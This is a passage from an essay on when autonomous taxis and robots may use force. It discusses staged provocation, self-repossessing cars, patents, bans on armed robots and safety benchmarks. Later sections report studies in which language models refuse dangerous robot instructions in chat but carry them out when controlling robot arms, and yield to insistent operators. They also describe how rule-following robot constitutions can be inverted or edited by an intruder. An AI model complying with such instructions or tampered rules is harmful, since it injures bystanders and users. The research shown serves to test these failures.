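A passenger could trick an autonomous taxi into using force against another passenger. He could scream, throw himself about and press the emergency button while the woman next to him tries to calm him down. On the cabin camera, she might seem to be grabbing him. He could also insult her, or pinch her where the camera cannot see, until she hits him. Better sensors would not help in that case, because she really did hit him.

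Under the Model Penal Code, a person who provokes an attack in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker may not then use deadly force in response. A car that defended the provoker would be like Young, the New York rescuer, who had no more right to use force than the person he was rescuing. But the car would have only a few seconds of video to determine who provoked whom, while a jury can hear from witnesses months later.

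A rule that responds to any violence can be applied to the victim, as happened with domestic violence laws. From the 1980s, many American states required officers to arrest anyone they had good reason to believe had hit a partner. Officers sometimes arrested women who had hit back, and advocates reported that some abusers learned to call the police first. Many states then told officers to work out who the main aggressor was, partly from the couple's history and from which injuries looked defensive. A car cannot examine injuries, and it usually has no information about a couple's history.

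Even a few staged attacks could undermine the rule. Suppose there are ten real attacks in a million rides, the invented rate, and a detector catches all of them and is wrong only when an attack is staged. If people stage four attacks in the same million rides and all four fool the detector, only 10 of the 14 passengers it flags, or 71 per cent, are real attackers. In the worked example, a company that gave full weight to an attacker's injuries needed a probability above 75 per cent that the passenger was a real attacker before restraint was the best response.

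### Publishing the trigger or hiding it

If a company announces that its cars restrain any passenger who hits another twice, someone who wants a fellow passenger restrained can plan to provoke two punches. The company could keep the trigger secret, but he could still find it by trial and error. Suppose each staged scene has a 10 per cent chance of working, and a failure costs him only the fare. After 20 rides, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The company could ban accounts that raise several alarms, but that would also ban a woman whose partner repeatedly attacks her.

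Keeping the rule secret also harms honest passengers. They cannot avoid behaviour that they don't know will trigger force, and someone the car restrains by mistake cannot show that it broke its own rule. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the rule treats different groups alike.

The American tax authorities publish the tax code but keep secret the formula that helps them choose which returns to audit. That seems fair, because an audited taxpayer can still produce receipts and argue. A car company could likewise publish which conduct leads to which response while keeping its camera settings private. This works less well when the response is a locked seat belt, because the passenger can argue only after the belt has held him.

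It would be better if the car's response were useless to someone who stages an attack to trigger it. Staging an attack becomes more attractive as the response gets more severe and targets one person more precisely. If the car just stops and unlocks the doors, it treats everyone inside the same way, and the provoker gains little that he couldn't get by asking it to pull over. He might still use this to strand somebody in a bad place, so the car should consider that risk when choosing where to stop.

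### When the owner widens the rule

A company that has installed locks and belts to stop assaults will soon notice other uses for them. Suppose a payment fails on one ride in 1,000, and the car holds the passenger until he pays. At September's level of about 1.5 million rides a month, Waymo's California fleet would hold passengers over payment about 1,500 times a month. At the invented rate of one attack per 100,000 rides, it would face about 15 attacks in the same period. About 99% of the times the company used the devices would therefore be to collect payment.

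The law mostly forbids detaining passengers until they pay, but it has a gap that a company could try to use. In 1838 an English court held that an innkeeper could not detain a guest, or take the coat he was wearing, to make him pay a bill. But in 1905 a ferry company in Sydney stopped a man called Robinson from leaving its wharf. He had paid a penny to enter, missed his boat and refused to pay another penny to go out. In 1910 the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, ruled for the company because it could set a reasonable condition for leaving by the turnstile. A taxi company might therefore write into its terms that the doors open only on payment. A court would probably be less willing to accept this, because Robinson could have waited for the next ferry, while a passenger in a locked car would have no other way out.

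Protesters are another likely target of a defensive rule. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which made the cars stop. Waymo called it vandalism and said it would notify the police. The cones hurt nobody, although they delayed passengers and other traffic. Software that treated all interference with the car as an attack would put these activists in the same category as the man who threatened to murder Fulop and his friends.

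Patent filings show how fully inventors have already developed such ideas. A filing describes an invention, and its numbered claims define what the applicant wants the exclusive right to make. Large companies apply to patent far more inventions than they build. Ford alone received more than 1,300 patents in 2022 (Fortune, 2023).

### Tear gas for the wrong key

Toyota's filing *Vehicle Fragrance Dispenser* (2019) mainly describes a car that recognises an occupant's phone and blows a chosen scent through its air vents. Claim 4 adds tear gas, which the car releases into the cabin when its immobiliser detects an illegitimate attempt to start the engine. The immobiliser checks whether a code in the key's chip matches the car's own. If the codes do not match, or the key has no chip, the engine does not start, and the car closes off the perfumes and sprays the gas through a spare channel.

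The system releases the gas based on the key, so it would treat a thief, a confused neighbour and an owner with a cheap copied key the same. The filing does not describe a warning or any check for a child in the back seat. As an example of the gas, it suggests chloroacetophenone, the ingredient of the original Mace spray, on the grounds that it has relatively few side effects. Police forces have largely replaced that chemical with less toxic ones, and doctors have recorded deaths after people breathed it in closed rooms. Fox News' *Toyota's tear gas system designed to smoke out car thieves* notes that Toyota had announced no plans to put the system in production cars.

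### A car that collects its own debt

Ford's filing, *Systems and Methods to Repossess a Vehicle*, does not involve a thief. A lender's computer sends the owner a notice about a missed payment, through the car or a phone. If the owner does not acknowledge it, the pressure increases in steps, which Rossmann Group wiki's *Ford repossession patent* sets out with quotations from the filing:

1. The car disables conveniences such as cruise control, powered seats and the radio, perhaps for a few days.
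2. It then disables the air conditioning, the remote key and the automatic door locks, which the filing says may cause "an additional level of discomfort".
3. It may play an unpleasant sound whenever the owner is inside, varying the pitch and rhythm, with no way for the owner to turn it off.
4. It locks the owner out, or disables parts such as the engine, the accelerator or the steering.
5. If it can drive itself, it goes to the repossession company, or to a junkyard if it is not worth selling.

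Ford's steps resemble the range of responses that a defensive car might have, from mild to severe, although the lockout keeps people out of the car and so is not confinement in the sense used here. Each step follows because the last one failed to make somebody pay. Force used in self-defence has to stop when the danger stops, whereas Ford's steps can start without any danger and stop only when the owner responds or the lender has the car.

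The abstract also says that the car may lift the lockout briefly in an emergency. Something must then recognise the emergency, which raises the same difficulties as a lock for violent passengers. In 2014 The New York Times reported that lenders had fitted about two million American cars with cruder devices that let them block the engine from starting. Mary Bolender, of Las Vegas, could not drive her feverish daughter to hospital because her lender had disabled her car over a payment that was three days late.

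Ford said it had no plan to use its invention. The company stopped answering the patent office's queries, and the office marked the application as abandoned in October 2023, according to The Record's *Ford drops attempt to patent tech allowing lenders to remotely meddle with cars*. A spokesperson told F&I Magazine that Ford was no longer pursuing "this idea". Other companies sell products with some of the same features. Charles Davis, in a payments trade magazine, describes a Sekurus product that flashes a red light at late payers and can immobilise their cars. Another filing, *Methods and Systems Related to Automatic Collection Technology* (2014), describes a computer that sets the date for disabling a borrower's property "without human involvement".

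There is a reasonable case for cars that repossess themselves. In the law journal article *Transformers*, Schwartz (2025) points out that repossession agents and car owners sometimes fight, which would happen less often if nobody had to come to the house. Lenders might also accept borrowers whom they now turn away. But American law lets a lender take a car without going to court only if the lender does not breach the peace, and in many courts an owner who comes out and objects is enough to make the taking unlawful. If the car drives itself away at 3 a.m., the owner has nobody to object to. Schwartz cites a figure of more than 4,000 repossessions a day in 2023. If one in 100 were a mistake, 40 people a day would wrongly lose their cars. Human agents have also occasionally towed away a car with a child inside.

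### When the police want a passenger

The third filing, *Mobile law enforcement communication system and method* (Marron, Suppelsa and Doutre, 2018), describes a self-driving vehicle, operated by the police, for people whom an officer has detained or arrested. Motorola Solutions, the inventors' employer, received its patent, while Ford did not. The patent shows that an examiner accepted the invention as new, but not that the company has built it or that a court would allow it.

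The officer puts the detainee in the back of the vehicle and stays in the field. A virtual assistant works out his main language, reads him his rights and shows them on a screen. The vehicle can test his breath, scan his fingerprints and check for metal, and it uses facial recognition to search criminal records. It connects him by video to a lawyer and an on-call judge, who may hear his plea, set bail or decide the whole case. If the sensors find weapons or drugs, the system can send the judge a request for a search warrant. The vehicle then drives him to his home, a shelter, a police station or jail.

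Much of what the patent describes would be better for a detainee than hours in a cell. He would hear his rights in a language he understands and could speak to a lawyer at once, and their private conversations would be excluded from the recording. A human officer has decided to detain him, so the software does not have to recognise an attack. But the officer stays in the field, so nobody is beside the detainee if he stops breathing. The vehicle also accepts fines and bail payments, and a frightened person may plead guilty and pay because that seems the quickest way home.

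The police could ask a driverless taxi company to bring them a passenger. In *Dunaway v. New York* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that officers acted unlawfully when they took a man to a station for questioning without enough evidence to arrest him. The same objection would probably apply if a taxi took a passenger to the station at an officer's request, because courts often treat a private company acting for the police as part of the police.

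However, the constitutional limits on searches and seizures generally don't apply to a company acting on its own initiative. The San Mateo stop was an example, based on what is public so far, because Waymo called the police. Officers therefore have a reason to prefer that companies volunteer information. An informal understanding about what police want reported could give them much of what a formal request would, with less scrutiny from a judge.

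Waymo's published rules cover watching passengers but leave open when the company may hold a passenger or carry one to the police. Petrow-Cohen (2026), in *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*, quotes a company support page that allows the use of cabin cameras and microphones in an emergency or to "promote safety and security". Staff may watch live video "in more urgent circumstances", and the company says it does not use facial recognition to identify people. The phrase "safety and security" is broad enough to cover most things an officer might ask for.

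The promise not to identify faces protects privacy, but a car asked to deliver a suspect would then probably have to rely on the account that booked the ride. People book taxis for their children, parents and friends. In 2018 police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina for murder, partly because Google's records placed a device logged in to his account near the scene. Another man had apparently been using the device, and Molina spent nearly a week in jail before police released him.

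Governments can also direct a whole fleet. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. There is good reason for this, because driverless taxis had repeatedly got in the way of fire engines. But the same order, sent during a demonstration, would remove the taxis that people had planned to take home.

### When somebody else controls the car

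If a car's doors and motion obey remote commands, anyone who controls those commands, owner or not, can confine the people inside. Krebs on Security's *When Your Used Car is a Little Too ‘Mobile’* (2020) describes a man who could still access an electric car remotely, without breaking into anything, years after his lease ended. In Austin in 2010, a former car dealership employee remotely disabled more than 100 customers' cars, or set off their horns, through the system the dealership used on late payers.

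### One changed line

A laboratory experiment shows how little someone would have to change in a protective machine to misuse it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a test with two 60-centimetre-tall humanoid robots. One stood in for a human and had to choose between two spots on the floor that served as buttons. The other was a helper that had information about which button was correct.

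About once a second, the helper predicted from the "human's" direction which button she was heading for. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored the outcome for each of them as

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Somebody standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and somebody a metre away scores almost 1. The helper picked the action with the best total, provided that the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

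The researchers then changed the one line that set the total:

| Version | Total to maximise | What the helper did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the correct button when she was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when she was heading for the correct one |

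The helper used the same predictions about the human in all three versions. This supports the researchers' main claim that a machine able to work out what would help a person can also work out what would harm her. But the "aggression" was bad advice in a game, and the other robot followed it because the researchers, who had full access to the code, had programmed it to. The experiment therefore doesn't show how easily an outsider could change a commercial car, or whether people would trust the altered machine for long.

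The competitive version is probably the better model of a company that misuses its cars, because a company seldom wants to hurt its customers as an end in itself. Suppose nobody in the worked example is attacking anybody, but A has not paid his fare. Restraining him does 10 units of harm and prevents none, so the car leaves him alone. Now the engineers add a term for the company's losses and value an unpaid fare at 11 units. If holding A makes him pay, restraint totals 10 and doing nothing totals 11, so the car restrains him.

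Checking the software can catch some changes of this kind. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, modelled an earlier ethical robot and proved that the modelled robot kept people out of harm's way whenever it could. A similar proof would fail for the aggressive helper, so attempting one could reveal tampering by an intruder. But the method doesn't test whether the priorities are right. If the company has decided that unpaid fares justify restraint, the check can only confirm that the car follows that decision.

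### Guards and locks

The strongest reply to these concerns is that people misuse ordinary protection too. Guards take bribes, abusers use door locks to trap their partners, and police officers make false arrests. A driverless taxi also has no driver who could attack the passenger. In Uber's first safety report, drivers made up roughly half of the people accused of sexual assault. A driverless car that occasionally used force wrongly might still be safer than a car with a driver, and its cameras would record what happened.

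That is a good reply to the claim that possible misuse rules out protective machines, but it works less well for a fleet. Suppose that each of 1,000 guards has a 1 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order to lock people in. If they decide independently, about ten obey and the rest refuse. If a single team controls 1,000 cars and has the same 1 per cent chance of obeying, the average number of cars that lock their doors is still ten, but either all of them do or none do. Guards don't decide independently, since they copy each other and fear their superiors, but some do refuse. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an officer at a crossing in the Berlin Wall, opened the barrier to the crowd without orders to do so.

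A fleet can also recover faster, because one update could unlock every car, whereas a firm with 1,000 bad guards has to retrain or replace them one by one. This helps most against outsiders, such as a passenger who stages attacks or an intruder the company discovers. It helps much less when the company or the government gave the order, because the people who would have to send the update wanted the doors locked.

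## Which limits on machine force exist, and what does each leave open?

A ban on force prevents more mistakes and misuse than any other limit. A car without a stun device cannot stun the wrong person, even if its software misinterprets a scene or someone else gains control of it. But under a ban, the car also cannot protect people in danger when only force would save them.

### Bans on armed robots

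In October 2022 six robot makers pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (Fortune, 2022). The companies were worried about armed machines that anyone can buy and that can reach places where people live and work. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (Open Robotics, 2022) describes a year of discussion among them before the pledge.

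In 2022, six robotics companies, including Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. None of the six operated robotaxis, and nobody enforces the pledge. It covers only weapons, so a company could keep it and still build a machine that locks people in or pins them down. Makers also can't control what buyers do with their robots. In 2024 an Ohio company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, and reporters thought the robot was probably made by Unitree.

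A government can punish people who break a ban, but it can also lift the ban. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use remote-controlled robots carrying explosives to kill people in extreme cases. Dallas police had killed a gunman this way in 2016. A week later, after protests, the board banned deadly force by police robots and sent the question back to a committee. The board had to vote because a 2021 California law requires local approval and yearly review of military equipment that police use. A majority of the board could therefore lift the ban. The ban also doesn't cover robots that hurt people without killing them, or privately owned robots.

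State laws on armed robots are patchy. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but a late amendment left stun guns and pepper spray legal. A Massachusetts bill that Boston Dynamics supported would have banned weaponised robots, with exceptions for the military and bomb squads, but it did not pass in the session that began in 2023. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That law covers only weapons that can kill or seriously injure, and the FAA does not regulate indoor flights.

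The longest dispute has been over a drone that stuns people. Axon, which makes the Taser, asked its ethics board to assess a narrow version that police would use instead of a gun when approaching a shooter would endanger officers. The Record reports that the board considered this for more than a year and that a majority advised against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive Rick Smith announced a plan for Taser drones in schools. He compared them to fire sprinklers, according to The Markup (2023). Fortune (2022) reports that a drone could ram a gunman if its Taser failed.

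Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, saying there were "far less harmful alternatives". Their objection applies the condition of necessity to a whole policy instead of a single use of force. Smith paused the programme and, in a statement quoted by Police Magazine, called the drone "an idea, not a product". But by late 2023 Axon had announced partnerships with drone companies and bought a maker of military drones.

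In autumn 2026 Deltona High School in Florida installed a similar system from another company, becoming the first school in the country with drones meant to confront a gunman, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. The system, Campus Guardian Angel, keeps drones around the building. When someone presses a panic button, pilots in Austin, Texas, fly the nearest ones at the gunman with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. If those fail, a drone can ram the attacker at up to 60 miles an hour.

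The company says it won't use lethal weapons, but the drone itself could do serious damage if it hit someone's head. Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) gives the drone's weight as about two pounds. At 60 miles an hour, a drone of that weight has roughly 325 joules of kinetic energy, nearly three times that of a fast baseball pitch. Hartman (2026), in *Photos*, says the drones can also shoot "powdered bullets", but Geo News says they fire no projectiles of any kind.

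The drone system costs about $8 per pupil per month, or around $144,000 a year for a school of 1,500. Florida's legislature gave three districts $557,000 for a trial, and Georgia's set aside $550,000 for five schools. No drone has yet been used against a real gunman. In Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, the school-safety consultant Kenneth Trump said he saw "a high risk of unintended consequences". That risk is hard to assess from demonstrations, because nobody panics and everybody knows who the gunman is.

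### Requiring a person's decision

The drone company says that people, not AI, fly its drones. Straight Arrow describes a large team for each emergency. Besides the pilots, one person tracks the gunman, another picks the best camera angles, and a commander, usually with experience of hostage rescue, oversees them. Four more talk to police, teachers and whoever raised the alarm. If a pupil is carrying a gun but not firing it, the team can first use the drone's radio to try to talk him into putting it down. The company plans to ask local police for permission to use force, but in an emergency, when force is most likely, it won't wait for an answer and will authorise force itself.

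A robotaxi company has far fewer people for each machine. Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A separate team in the United States deals with the emergency services. One assistant can cover 43 cars as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a blackout left Waymos stuck across San Francisco, and the Los Angeles Times reports that more than 60 of them had to be moved out of the way. If 300 cars needed help at once and each request took two minutes, 70 assistants would get to the last 20 cars after eight minutes.

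Human authorisation may come too late even when the answer is prompt. California's 2026 rules give a robotaxi company 30 seconds to answer a call from an emergency official, while pressure on both sides of the neck can make a person pass out in about ten seconds. The drone company aims to reach a gunman within 15 seconds of an alert and disable him within 60. Human authorisation is better suited to slow events, such as the San Mateo stop or the six-minute attack on Fulop's taxi. In a fast attack, the car should stop, unlock the doors and speak without waiting for authorisation, because those responses do little harm if the alarm is false.

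A remote operator solves one legal problem, because self-defence depends on what the defender believes and software arguably cannot hold beliefs. The law does not require the defender to be present, and the staff in San Mateo probably had a reasonable but false belief. But an operator at a desk is not under attack, so a court could expect more reflection from her than from a frightened passenger. She can usually ask a question before approving a shock. She would also need grounds to believe that nothing milder would work, and a few seconds of video seldom provide them.

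People also see different things in the same video. In 2007 the US Supreme Court relied on police footage of a car chase to rule that no reasonable jury could doubt that the fleeing driver had endangered the public. When Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the footage to 1,350 Americans, most agreed with the Court, but a sizeable minority did not, and views varied with race, income and politics. Eugene Caruso and colleagues found in 2016 that people who watched a shooting in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had meant to kill. An operator who slows the video down to be careful could therefore become too sure of what she saw.

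A rule that requires approval should specify what happens when nobody answers. If the car may use force after a timeout, approval is optional in the emergencies the company wrote the rule for. If it may not, some victims will get no help beyond an open door and a loud noise. Forbidding force without approval is still safer, because alarms would rarely be right.

### Cars that can move, open and make noise

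A company can also let the software decide how to respond but limit what the car can do. The car might be able to drive off, unlock its doors, flash its lights and talk, but never touch or hold anyone. Cooney and colleagues list several responses of this kind for robots in general, including calming, distracting and filming an attacker. They also imagine a house that opens a door to let a victim in. This table applies such limits to cases already described.

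| Case | Doors that always open from inside | Moving away | Sound, light or a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys with a toy gun in San Mateo | They could leave, perhaps in front of armed officers | No help | A question might have revealed the toy |
| Man attacking Fulop's taxi | No help, but no harm if the outside stays locked | Probably the best response | Uncertain |
| One passenger choking another | Helps only if the victim can break free | No help | Might startle the attacker or draw a crowd |
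| Woman with dementia opening the door at speed | Dangerous without a short delay | No help | A calm voice while the car pulls over |
| People trapped in the burning Cybertruck | Might have saved them | No help | No help |

Limits on movement need the most careful wording. Many designers treat stopping as the safe choice whenever a person is close. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newest model for directing robots halts a humanoid when somebody is nearby and restarts it only when the area is clear. This rule is sensible for a robot moving boxes, but a similar one kept Fulop's taxi beside his attacker. A ban on touching people, rather than on moving near them, might have let the taxi leave sooner.

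Car doors need to keep attackers out but let rescuers in. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief near Phoenix, wants one standard way for firefighters to open the doors, immobilise the car and contact the company, because they can't look up each model on a four-minute response, according to the Los Angeles Times. But if the method is simple and public, an attacker can learn it too. A code that the company gives only to emergency services would reduce this problem, but it would fail if the car had no power.

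If an attacker is holding on to a passenger, the best such a car can do is stop near other people, open its doors and make enough noise that somebody comes.

### Rules in plain English

When somebody asked roboticists in 2009 why they had not built Asimov's Laws into their machines, they answered that the Laws are in English and nobody could program that. Language models have removed this obstacle, since an engineer can now put written rules in front of every request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a set of rules a constitution. They work at Google DeepMind, and they had models write the rules too:

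1. Take an ordinary photograph of a home or office, and have a model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw.
2. Have an image generator make the change.
3. Have a model write good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, plus a rule that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
4. Combine many of these rules into a constitution.
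5. Invent a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer, amend the rule, and repeat.

The team built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test the results. It measures how often a model's answers match human judgements about whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution in a given scene. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best constitution reached 84.3 per cent, so the model's answers still differed from people's about one time in six.

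The amendments can weaken a limit on force. In one example, a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because the First Law forbids it to injure anyone, so the amendment process adds that the robot should minimise harm. This works better for a robot surgeon, but in a taxi it would replace a flat ban on injuring people with the kind of weighing in the worked example, without anybody having decided how much an attacker's injuries count.

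Long, detailed constitutions held up better against misuse than short, general ones when the researchers told a model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. An intruder who could edit the constitution could easily bypass this protection. The team therefore proposes a separate, guarded "safety brain" that would check every instruction before the robot acts, but it has not built one. It also warns that its constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

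### What the safety scores measure

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the benchmark that covers moving scenes and the limits of a robot's own body. Its 319 written scenes and 287 short generated videos are based on hospital injury reports. The three strongest models then available picked the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3 per cent of the time on average, but the best score for predicting how an action would change the danger was 74 per cent.

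The models recognised risks less well in video than in text. The gap was 27 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. In another part of the test, a model had to point out objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. They also had difficulty with timing, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the last useful moment to intervene to within half a second in only 56 per cent of the videos.

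Newer models probably do better, but their scores would still be weak evidence of how well they judge force against an attacker. The questions cover possible injuries and their severity, not who started a fight or who has a right to hit back. The researchers also removed scenes on which their human raters disagreed, including videos where the raters' chosen moments for intervening were too far apart. This makes the answers more reliable, but it excludes the kind of scene that would be hardest for a taxi to handle, in which sensible people watching the same struggle give different answers.

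In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct a robot's other software. According to Hansen and Xu, it tests whether such a model enforces safety limits, monitors its surroundings, judges what is physically feasible and asks people when it is unsure. Asking when unsure is valuable for a machine that might misread a play fight. However, *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that the benchmark does not settle what a given robot is authorised to do at a given site. A hospital might let a robot block a doorway to stop a confused patient, but a taxi company has no such authority over a passenger.

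A model can also refuse a dangerous instruction in conversation but follow it when controlling a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. In another, a knife lay beside a loaf of bread and a baby doll, and the model was told to stab the thing that was not the bread. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests in text, but only 19 per cent when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot using its camera images. On the real robot, they refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials.

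Missing information does not explain the drop in refusals. When the models were told that a black brick was a lithium power bank, they refused to put it in water in 68 of 70 text samples, but never while controlling the robot arms. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. This change within the same model is striking, but the study used only one wording for each task, and stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so the percentages should not be read as rates of real injury.

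Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, found a similar change, but not in every model. He tested six models on requests that sounded harmless but were dangerous in the scene, such as putting down a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The 11,480 trials also included harmless versions for comparison. The share of dangerous requests that ended in the dangerous action rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent when the model controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from three models whose developers publish their weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 per cent, while the GPT models stayed at or below 10 per cent throughout.

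Sun and colleagues also tested two of those GPT models, and found that every model in their study refused less often when it was given control of a robot. The two studies used different tasks, wording and scoring, so it is unclear why their results differ. A taxi company could not rely on either study to predict how its own model would use the locks and belts in its cars.

In 73 per cent of Alt's unsafe trials, the model had flagged the hazard before going ahead, so a rule that makes a model notice danger may not make it stop. Alt also found that models that had declined gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. A passenger who keeps telling the car to hold somebody down, and says he will take responsibility, would apply the same pressure.

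Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following cannot show whether a model makes safe decisions. Their benchmark includes 540 tasks that unfold over time. A good test of a machine that might use force would have to continue after contact, because a person's reaction to being held changes the scene the model is judging. Neither Alt nor Sun and colleagues asked a model to decide whether to use force on an attacker.

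### An AI that obeys the law

Designers could train machines to obey existing laws instead of writing new rules for them. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue for this in "Law-Following AI" (2025). They worry about AI agents that would break the law for whoever gives them orders. They propose designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their owners demand them. They also argue that the law should impose duties on such agents, which would not require giving them rights.

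Making cars follow the law would help most against an owner who misuses a fleet. A car that followed the law on false imprisonment would refuse to hold a passenger over an unpaid fare, whatever the company wanted. This would also address the worry about a single team controlling 1,000 cars, since each car could refuse an unlawful order. But every car would interpret the law the same way, so they would all share any mistake.

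The proposal gives less guidance on defence. The law of self-defence mostly permits force rather than requiring it, so a machine can obey that law by never using force. The main exception is a duty to protect. In 1985 California's highest court held that a bus company must take reasonable steps to protect passengers from attacks by other passengers, and a court might well apply this to a robotaxi. A company can usually meet this duty by calling the police, stopping or letting people off, so a law-following car has a strong reason to do those things but hardly ever a legal reason to do more.

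If a designer did let the car go further, it would have to apply words such as "reasonable" and "necessary" by itself. Courts decide what those words mean case by case, after hearing witnesses. The car would have to predict a court's decision about a scene it can only partly interpret.

### Records and liability afterwards

A company that must explain every use of force has a reason to be careful, but only if somebody finds out what the car did. The rules so far are mostly about crashes. California law requires a driverless car to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and its operator must report collisions to the state. A car could keep a passenger locked in for ten minutes without triggering either duty. The state commission that licenses robotaxi services also requires a passenger safety plan covering how the company will deal with hostile people in and around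 the car. The requirement does not specify when the car may confine or hurt one of them.

European rules leave a similar gap. The EU's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires some software-based safety systems to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. These records would be very useful after a wrongful restraint, but the regulation excludes weapons, and cars fall under separate vehicle laws. For other machines, it treats injury as a hazard for designers to reduce and makes no special provision for attackers. The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems but mostly leaves cars to future vehicle legislation.

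To be useful to investigators, a record of force would need to include the car's speed and position, the video, the software's estimate of whether an attack was under way, the milder responses it rejected, any warning it gave, and the times at which an operator looked, approved the force and released the person. An outside body should be able to get the record without the company's consent, because a company may want to keep it private, as Omnilert did with its picture of the Doritos packet.

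Compensation has gaps too. EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, and people injured by a defect need not prove that the maker was careless. The rules cover physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, so a passenger who is only frightened when a car wrongly locks her in for ten minutes would have to rely on national law. In America she could sue for false imprisonment, but many companies' terms require private arbitration, so other passengers may never hear of the case.

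Liability can also push companies towards the wrong response. If a car's belt breaks a passenger's wrist, the company will probably pay. If the company instead delivers him to armed officers on a mistaken report, the city pays for the operation and may be liable for what the officers do. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in the Los Angeles Times that companies lose much of their incentive to act when somebody else takes on the responsibility. He was talking about the ordinary emergencies that cities handle for robotaxi companies, but his argument is stronger when the company's call brings armed police. A liability rule for machine force should therefore also cover harm that follows from a careless call to the police.
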